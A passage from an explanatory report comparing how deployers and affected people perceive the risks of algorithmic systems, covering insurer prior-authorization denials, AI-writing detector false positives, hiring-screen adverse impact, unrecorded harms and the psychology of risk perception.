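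Internal documents show that insurers took such savings into account. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. One of them, CVS, calculated that it had saved over $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. It also tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that the model threatened profits. In 2022 it put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

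UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The minutes don't show whether that evidence was strong, so the model may have been correcting mistaken approvals or producing mistaken denials. In 2022, a working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its weakest denials or to identify denials that patients wouldn't challenge.

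The Senate staff did not establish that algorithms caused the rise in denials. They wrote that the figures were troubling whether software or human discretion caused them.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published newer figures on how often insurers deny post-acute care and how often they back down. KFF summarises them:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
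|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) reports that 95% of appealed denials were overturned, but most denials were never appealed. Of every 100 denials for skilled nursing facilities, patients or their doctors appealed 18 and won about 17. The other 82 were not reviewed again, so the share of all 100 that were mistaken could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 were correct, to 99%, if none were.

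A denial reversed on appeal was not necessarily a mistake. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, the plan's public star rating suffers, so an insurer may prefer to give in early. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may also have lacked the right documents. Still, patients who win have usually waited for care, and initial denials delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average.

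The trade site DistilINFO reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict tool, handled about half of the skilled nursing requests that the inspector general examined. It denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that were appealed. These figures cover everything naviHealth's staff did, so they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

The lawsuits make stronger claims, but these are still allegations. The Lokken plaintiffs estimate nH Predict's error rate at about 90%, but they base this on appeals, which they say only about 0.2% of patients made, so the true rate could be almost anything. Potter, a critic of the industry, also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's projection. UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict does not decide coverage. A separate suit alleges that another insurer,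 Cigna, used software that let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

In March the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the savings it projected for post-acute claims and on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care. These could show whether coordinators had reason to follow the tool against their own judgment. But the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. A manager choosing software today may not worry much about a verdict that far away.

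Physicians mostly side with patients. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, six in ten were concerned that AI would increase denials, and 26% said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalisation or death. The survey covered prior authorization of every kind, so it doesn't show that AI caused the reported harm. Physicians also have a financial interest in approvals, because they earn money from the treatments.

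### Medicare's pilot

Medicare's WISeR pilot ties the pay of the companies that review requests directly to refusals. Hanson reports that they receive a percentage of the savings, which the Government Accountability Office found to be based on requests that "did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores also reduce its pay.

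These rules discourage careless denials, but they don't make the contractor bear the patient's loss. A contractor that wrongly refuses an injection and loses the appeal ends up in roughly the same financial position as if it had approved the injection, apart from any quality penalty. If the patient doesn't appeal, the contractor keeps whatever it gained by refusing, and most wrongful refusals may go unappealed. In 2022, before the pilot, patients in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

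Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

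If most of the care the pilot stopped was wasteful, the pilot is saving taxpayers money and sparing patients pointless procedures. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) opposes the pilot but explains its rationale, which is that traditional Medicare encourages doctors to order more services by paying them for each one. The two-party model applies to doctors too, since a doctor who recommends an injection earns a fee, while taxpayers cover most of the cost and the patient takes the medical risk.

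### Losses that deployers' records omit

Some patients who went without an injection may never have received a denial. Michael Barnett, who co-wrote the study, suggested that doctors were adapting to the new system. If a doctor stops offering a treatment because of the paperwork, the contractor has no request to deny, and its denial rate stays low.

Lost time is also easy to miss. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard prior authorization request in 2025. That figure covers only the time from request to decision, not the hours a doctor's staff spend assembling records or the time spent on any appeal. Physicians told the AMA that they and their staff spend an average of 13 hours a week on prior authorization, and 79% said some patients abandon treatment because of it. In an insurer's accounts, an abandoned treatment looks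 the same as an unnecessary one that the insurer avoided.

Workplace monitoring produces many records, but they are mostly about the staff. An employer may know to the minute how long a call-centre agent was away from his desk, but not know that the agent now cuts short calls from lonely customers because staying on the line lowers his score in the software. If agents resign because of this, managers can easily attribute the resignations to pay.

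The only record of a harm to dignity may be a closed file. When a school clears a student of using AI to write her essay, the district can record that its process worked, while the student may mainly remember that a teacher she liked thought she was lying.

People can also lose skills without anyone noticing. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. A hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted colonoscopies would have missed this drop. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

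Records omit some benefits as well. A patient who avoids a useless injection, and the infection it would have given her, never finds out.

### Power and optimism

So far, the deployer has estimated the risk correctly but borne little of it. Being in charge might also make people see less risk. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky report five studies of this idea. People who generally felt powerful judged risks more optimistically, as did people prompted to think about having power. People who felt powerful also tended to make riskier choices.

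Later studies suggest that the effect is less dependable. Maner and colleagues (2007), in *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo*, found that people who strongly wanted power could become more cautious once they had it, especially if they might lose it. Ranehill and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, repeated a much-publicised power-posing experiment with 200 people. Standing in an expansive posture made participants say they felt more powerful, but it didn't make them take more risks. This suggests that a brief feeling of power may not change behaviour much, although the experiment did not repeat Anderson and Galinsky's studies.

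None of these experiments involved executives buying AI, and feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is very different from running a hospital. Executives are more optimistic about AI than their staff, which fits the theory but also fits the simpler explanation that executives have more to gain. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking executives only how often a tool makes a particular mistake and checking their answers against an audit, because someone who merely has more to gain could still get the number right.

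### What deployers stand to lose

Deployers can fairly object that they risk much more than the insurer in the model does. UnitedHealth is defending the Lokken case while large employers sue it for approving too many claims, so mistakes in either direction can end up in court. After the inspector general's reports, a Democratic and a Republican senator demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Sen. Blumenthal's office. Hanson reports that in the WISeR pilot, Medicare threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, whose online portal was late. The physicians who sign denials also have professional duties to patients and could lose their licences.

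The model can include these costs. Suppose that one harm in ten becomes public, and that each public harm costs the invented insurer $90,000 in business, which goes to its rivals. The insurer then expects to lose $9,000 per harm on top of the $1,000 it already bears. Its threshold falls from 4% to 0.4%, the same threshold it would have if it bore the patients' whole loss.

If every harm became public, the threshold would be about 0.04%. The insurer would reject a tool with an error rate of 0.2%, even though it saves twice as much as it costs patients and the insurer together. A school district might likewise reject a good reading tutor for fear of one bad headline.

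How much these pressures restrain a deployer therefore depends on which harms come to light. An insurer will hear from a family that sues, but it is much less likely to hear from a widower who had assumed the denial was correct and taken his wife home.

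## What deployers and affected people can each observe

A deployer that sincerely wants to count the harms of a system can still miscount them, because its data cover only part of what happens, and the people affected see a different part. For example, a school knows how many essays its software flagged, but not which of the flagged students were honest. One of those students may be certain that she wrote her own essay without knowing how the software treated everyone else's. The school and the student can both reason well from what they know and still reach very different estimates of the same risk.

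### The arithmetic of a false flag

Suppose a school uses the AI-writing detector from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and its 1,000 students each hand in 20 honest essays a year. The detector correctly passes 19,800 of those 20,000 essays, so the school can fairly call it 99% accurate on honest work.

A student cares about her risk over the whole year. If the errors are independent, she has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false flag in that time. About 182 of the 1,000 students would be falsely flagged at least once, and about 17 of them more than once.

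| False positive rate per honest essay | Chance of a false flag in one year (20 essays) | Chance over four years (80 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 4% |

The school and the student are both right, because the school is counting the share of essays falsely flagged and the student is counting the share of students. A school that wants no more than 1% of its honest students to face a false flag each year needs software that wrongly flags no more than one honest essay in 2,000.

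The errors may not be independent, because a student brings the same vocabulary and habits to every essay. In the extreme case, all 200 false flags would fall on the same ten students, 1% of the school, and the software would wrongly flag every essay they write. The school's overall error rate would still be 1%.

A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. Suppose students also hand in 2,000 essays written by AI, and the software catches 1,800 of them. It then raises 2,000 flags in total, and 200 of them, or 10%, are wrong. If students hand in only 200 AI-written essays and the software catches 180, more than half of the flags are wrong, even though the software works as well as before. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) recommends that its instructors avoid detectors. It cites a similar calculation by Bassett and colleagues and points out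 that a university doesn't know how many of its students use AI.

### How often current detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less than 1% of ordinary human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that people had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of which were fiction.

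Even a perfect score on 495 passages leaves some doubt. A detector with a true error rate of 0.6% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting that score. It would also have an 11% chance of falsely flagging a student at least once if the student submitted 20 essays a year. The passages also came from well-known writers, five from each, and teenagers may write differently.

For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran a larger test of detectors on essays that real applicants had submitted to an American master's programme in public policy. Almost all the essays from 2020 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, so any flag on them is almost certainly false. At their strictest settings, GPTZero and Pangram flagged between 0.0% and 0.3% of these essays, depending on the year. GPTZero's loosest setting, which also counts "mixed" and low-confidence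 verdicts, flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. Because each applicant had submitted at least five essays, 6.4% of applicants that year had at least one flagged.

That is close to what independent errors would produce, since 1 − 0.986⁵ is 6.8%. The false flags in this group were therefore spread widely rather than concentrated on a few writers. Isley and colleagues also found no higher false positive rate for international applicants. In a much-cited 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers. The detectors have changed since then, and applicants to a selective master's programme probably write more fluent English than many learners do.

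The 2023 study is still a useful warning about second opinions from detectors. According to Mount Royal University, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If the detectors had erred independently, they would have agreed on about three at most. A teacher who runs a suspicious essay through a second detector may therefore get the same mistake again.

Free tools can be far worse than the commercial ones. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The 13 didn't include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by humans raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others, so style affected the results. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. An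 error rate for AI detectors therefore means little without the product, version and setting.

Schools can set a detector to suit their tolerance for false accusations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first fix the highest false positive rate it will accept, then compare how much AI writing each detector catches within that limit. Of the four detectors tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI writing. But this limit applies to each passage, and at 0.5% per essay, a student still has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged each year. Students might reasonably ask the school to set the limit per student instead.

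All of these tests rely on writing from before ChatGPT, because nobody but the author can be sure who wrote a more recent essay. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. The flags alone can't show whether theologians use AI more or their recent prose resembles AI writing.

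The same researchers asked an AI model to improve the prose of the older abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results. Students and teachers could therefore disagree about flags on AI-polished essays, just as they might about brainstorming.

A university's disciplinary records don't show how often a detector is wrong either. Mount Royal University reports that Washington State University's review board dismissed 33% of cases of alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 because a detector had supplied the only evidence. The dismissals show that the evidence was too weak, but some of those students may have used AI. It would be a mistake to count the dismissals as false positives or the remaining two-thirds as correct flags.

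AI detector companies can test their products on far more writing than any school can. In 2023, after checking 800,000 older writing samples, Turnitin reported a false positive rate below 1% for documents its software scored as more than 20% AI-written. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) quotes the company's chief product officer acknowledging that "behind each false positive instance is a real student". But the company couldn't see what happened to any of those students after the flag.

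### A hiring tool that passed on average

Averages can also hide harm to a particular group, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found. The study used records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block their findings.

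Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client's role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. It recommended about 58% of applications on average. The researchers treat the rest as rejections, because a position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the software hadn't recommended.

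In American employment law, a hiring procedure has "adverse impact" if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the federal "four-fifths rule", regulators look for a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. Adverse impact can start an investigation or support a lawsuit, but it isn't automatically illegal. An employer can defend the procedure as necessary for the job, and the other side can respond that a less discriminatory one would have worked as well. A 2025 executive order has made future federal enforcement uncertain.

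Pymetrics researchers had earlier pooled all the applications and found no difference large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The new study reproduced that result and then checked each position separately.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Rate relative to white applicants | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
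|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The pooled figures showed a gap between Black and white applicants, but it was small enough to pass. The separate checks found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

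Pooling can hide this. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine of the jobs, the software recommends 58% of each group. For the tenth, it recommends 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule. When all ten jobs are pooled, the rates are 58.2% for white applicants and 56.2% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.97, which passes easily.

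Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, describes hypothetical software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the actual data, only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so dilution probably mattered more than large opposite gaps.

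The legal guidelines apply the test job by job, so the position-level check is more relevant to a person who wants a particular job. But about 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers could test only positions where enough people did, so they probably missed some cases. The share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is 10.6% after correcting for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions, and 17.6% without that correction. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job.

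An employer could have run this check on its own positions, but it could not have discovered the study's other main finding, about people whom the software rejected everywhere they applied. Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every application had independently faced the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed figure. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, were rejected for all ten.

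Several of the same researchers had predicted this pattern in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It arose at pymetrics because the company reused a person's game results for 330 days and some employers shared the same model. So if someone applied to four employers, her four chances were less independent than she may have thought.

For that applicant, being rejected everywhere is much worse than one rejection, because it can mean months without pay. Yet each employer sees only an ordinary rejection. To estimate how hard it would be to avoid being rejected everywhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to try 25 positions like those they had chosen to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

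Some of this agreement may be deserved, since ten recruiters working separately might also all reject a weak candidate. The researchers compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, total rejections were about as common as chance would predict. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be similarly appealing, so they had few of the differences in quality that would lead separate recruiters to agree. The comparison therefore can't establish how much of the excess came from sharing one vendor.

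### Where reports of harm get lost

A deployer could learn about harms missing from its own data by listening to complaints. But a complaint can affect a decision about a system only if the person harmed notices the harm, connects it to the system and tells someone. Whoever they tell then has to write it down and mention the system, and the record has to reach whoever can change or cancel the contract.

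Suppose the school's software produces its 200 false flags in a year. Teachers believe 150 of the students and drop the matter without recording it. Another 30 students accept a lower grade because an appeal would take weeks. The remaining 20 appeal to the principal, who clears them all, but only five of their files mention the software. When the district's technology office reviews the contract, it finds five known errors in 20,000 honest essays, a rate of 0.025%. The true rate is 1%, forty times higher. Nobody hid the other errors, and most went unrecorded because teachers sensibly believed the students and dropped the matter.

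In hiring, an applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether a recruiter read her application or software rejected her based on her score in an assessment game. The employer can check how the people it hired performed, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with harms in general, because their records miss some that patients can report. Weissman and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Patient-Reported Hospital Adverse Events with Medical Record Review*, interviewed 998 people who had stayed in Massachusetts hospitals and compared their accounts with their medical records. The interviews showed at least one adverse event, meaning an injury from care, in 23% of the patients, while the records showed one in 11%. The records contained 11 serious and preventable events. The interviews turned up 21 more that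 were missing from the records, nine of which appeared only after the patient had gone home.

The patient interviews also missed some events that were in the records, and the two sources agreed poorly. The researchers could interview only patients who were well enough, six to twelve months after they left hospital, by which time some had probably forgotten details. The study predates modern AI, but it suggests that a hospital relying only on its records would miss many of the harms its software causes.

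Trials in cancer care have tested what happens when patients' reports do reach someone who can act. Basch and colleagues (2016), in *Symptom Monitoring With Patient-Reported Outcomes During Routine Cancer Treatment*, randomly assigned 766 patients at a New York cancer centre to usual care or to reporting symptoms by computer. Nurses received an email whenever a symptom was severe or getting worse. Quality of life improved for 34% of the patients who reported symptoms and 18% of those in usual care. Of the patients who reported symptoms, 34% went to an emergency room, compared with 41% of those in usual care. In a follow-up published in 2017, median survival was five months longer in the group that reported symptoms.

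A larger trial by Basch's group, with 1,191 patients at 52 community cancer practices, confirmed the benefits for symptoms and physical function but found no difference in survival. The longer survival in New York may therefore have been due to chance or to something about that hospital. In both trials, the benefit came from combining regular questions, alerts and nurses with time to respond, so the results don't carry over to a complaints address that nobody monitors.

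Hospitals can also look for errors by testing a predictive model on their own patients. A model can work well where its developer built it but badly elsewhere, as happened with a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test, so patients of less profitable hospitals may be more exposed to errors that nobody has looked for.

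A federal summary of the 2024 survey gives higher figures. About four in five hospitals that used the models evaluated them for accuracy, and three in four evaluated them for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a quick check of last year's cases may count as an evaluation. A hospital's tests also depend on its own records. If nobody recorded that a patient got worse at home after an early discharge, the test will count a low-risk prediction for her as correct.

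### What affected people cannot see

Affected people usually know about some of the errors but not the total number of cases, so they can't work out an error rate. Suppose the school buys a much better detector that wrongly flags only one honest essay in 1,000. It would still produce about 20 false flags a year, so students could hear of a new one every couple of weeks and might well conclude that the software is hopeless. Many students report in surveys that they fear being falsely accused, but that fear could come from hearing such stories, in which case it would be weak evidence of the error rate.

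The stories that reach them are also unrepresentative. Students rarely tell their friends that the detector passed their essays, and some of those who deny using AI did use it. Of 2,000 AI-written essays, the original detector correctly flags 1,800. If a third of the students who submitted these deny using AI, their 600 false denials will circulate alongside the 200 true ones, and only a quarter of the denials that other students hear will be true. An honest student knows that her own denial is true, but her classmates don't.

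Patients hear a similarly uneven selection. A family whose mother lost her nursing care too early may talk to a reporter, while thousands of families whose claims went through quickly have nothing to report. Journalists and lawyers have good reasons to look for serious cases. The cases they find are good evidence that the harm can happen and of what it is like, but a poor guide to how common it is.

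Harms that a system prevented are the hardest for affected people to see. When a nurse in Basch's trial phoned a patient about worsening nausea and changed her medication, the patient couldn't know whether she would otherwise have ended up in an emergency room. The researchers could estimate the benefit only because they had a comparison group. If a hospital's software alerts a doctor to an infection a few hours early, the patient may never learn about the alert or what it prevented.

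A rejected job applicant who knows only that software turned her down also can't tell whether a person would have treated her better. Without the software, a recruiter with 2,400 applications might have read the first 200 and ignored hers. Human screening can also discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues note that in Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions. The 10.6% figure for pymetrics comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show which method is fairer.

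Deployers often don't know what would have happened without the system either, but they are much better able to find out. A hospital can introduce an alert on some wards a few months before others and compare the results. An employer can have a recruiter who hasn't seen the scores review a random sample of the applications its software rejected. Applicants and patients can ask for such a test, but they can't run it themselves.

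## How control, dread and trust shape judgments of risk

A school and a student who see the same error figures could still disagree about how risky an essay checker is. The school chose the software and can cancel it, while the student has no such control and would face the disciplinary hearing if it flagged her essay. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how such differences affect judgments of risk, first for hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides and more recently for AI.

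### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from historical records how much risk people will accept. He assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so past accident statistics should reflect what the public tolerates. He separated voluntary activities, where each person weighs the risk for himself, from involuntary ones, where a controlling body decides. He then compared each activity's death rate with an estimate of its benefit in dollars. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

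Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got very different curves. Acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the voluntary risk but about 64 times the involuntary risk. The curves also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the size of the benefit.

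Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but another reasonable method gave no more than about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative.

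Starr's method also treats whatever people put up with as something they accept. A call-centre manager does the same if she concludes from a low resignation rate that her staff are happy with software that scores their tone of voice. Some of them may not know what the software does, and others may stay because they need the wages.

### Dread, the unknown and expected deaths

Psychologists tried to avoid this problem by asking people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, or their spouses. Participants judged the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it,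 how new it is, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people tended to think that science understood new hazards poorly. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups correlated ratings, reduced them to two scores. Later studies used more hazards and more questions, and Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The score he called "dread" is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who benefits and who bears the risks. The other score, "unknown", is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, while bicycles scored low on both.

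People's overall ratings of risk followed dread closely and expected deaths less closely. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the ratings of several groups with the best available estimates of annual deaths. The correlation was 0.92 for 15 professional risk assessors, where 1 would be a perfect match, 0.62 for the League members and 0.50 for a group of students. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and the assessors ranked it 20th.

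When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an ordinary year, the League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30, so a belief that it usually killed a lot of people doesn't explain their judgment of its risk. Many participants were worried about a disastrous year instead. The assessors seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, while the others included how bad things could get and who would have a say. A hospital and its patients could misunderstand each other in the same way if the hospital reports an average error rate and the patients want to know what happens on the worst night.

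### Feelings, trust and worldview

People also tend to judge risk and benefit as opposites, so that what seems useful also seems safe. This is sometimes correct, since an essay checker that makes many false accusations is both more dangerous and less useful. But experiments suggest that feelings also play a part. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Participants often changed their judgment of the other too. The tendency to see risk and benefit as opposites was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

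Finucane and colleagues propose that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general good or bad feeling about it. If so, a salesman who shows hospital managers how much time a scheduling tool saves could lower their estimate of its error rate without telling them anything about errors. A newspaper story about one terrible error could likewise make patients doubt that the tool saves any time.

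When people know little about a hazard, they also rely on their trust in whoever manages it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, in *Perception of Hazards* (2000), asked students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities responsible for a hazard tended to see lower risks and higher benefits, but mainly for hazards they knew little about. Most patients can't inspect an insurer's software, so their opinion of it may depend heavily on how the insurer has treated them. Past treatment is a sensible clue if insurers that handle phone calls badly also test their software badly, but the two may be unrelated.

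People's general attitude to a technology can also shape their trust in its regulators. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon studied British attitudes to genetically modified food. Their data fitted this explanation better than the idea that trust shapes attitudes. A campaign to build trust in a hospital might therefore do little to change the minds of patients who already dislike its software.

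Judgments of risk also vary with sex and race. In *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk* (2000), Finucane, Slovic and colleagues surveyed Americans about a wide range of hazards and found that white men generally rated the risks lower than white women or people of other races did. In an earlier survey, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz had traced most of this "white male effect" to about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. These men had more education, higher incomes and more trust in institutions than other people, and were more conservative. They may have seen less risk because they had more control over technologies and gained more from them, or because they held different values.

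Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They surveyed about 1,800 Americans on whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and individualism or solidarity. For environmental risks, the white male effect came from white men who favoured hierarchy and individualism and were extremely sceptical of the risks. Kahan and colleagues argue that people reject claims of danger that threaten their own group's standing. For example, limits on industry threaten men who earn their status in industry. Kahan and Slovic also disagreed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about how far officials should defer to judgments formed in this way.

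None of these surveys covered AI, but Pew's comparison of experts with the public showed a similar difference between men and women.

### Seventy-one futures for AI

The most detailed application of these methods to AI is a German study by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, from "AI teaches students" to "AI destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 on how likely they were, how much risk they posed to the participant personally, how useful they would be, and how positive or negative they would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

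A survey company recruited people who roughly matched the German population, and 1,100 remained after the researchers removed 254 incomplete or careless responses. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and by emailing authors of AI papers. They contacted about 450 academics, and the final sample included 119. Most of these worked in Germany, 93 were men, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

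The experts saw less risk and more benefit on average, but the differences were modest. The table gives the averages for all 71 scenarios and for five that resemble real deployments.

| Scenario | Risk (experts / public) | Benefit (experts / public) | Overall value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 | +19 / +35 | +15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | +5 / +21 | +54 / +32 | +61 / +16 |
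| AI decides on medical treatments | +13 / +46 | +55 / +6 | +39 / −15 |
| AI teaches students | +4 / +27 | +40 / +9 | +22 / −12 |
| AI decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +56 / +58 | −2 / −30 | −22 / −46 |
| AI supervises our behaviour in public | +62 / +46 | −1 / +4 | −51 / −22 |

Answers varied a great deal within both groups, so the average gaps in risk, benefit and overall value were only about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). The experts' overall average was also slightly negative, partly because several of the scenarios were catastrophes.

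For medical treatments, the experts and the public disagreed about both the risk and the benefit. For hiring and firing, they saw almost the same risk, but the public thought AI would be much less useful. An employer who responded to the public's objections with evidence of safety would be addressing a point they already agree on with the experts. The experts were much more negative than the public about AI surveillance in public places. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, though, so small differences on any one scenario could easily be due to chance.

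Participants rated the risk to themselves, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in exposure, as with Pew's question about personal benefit.

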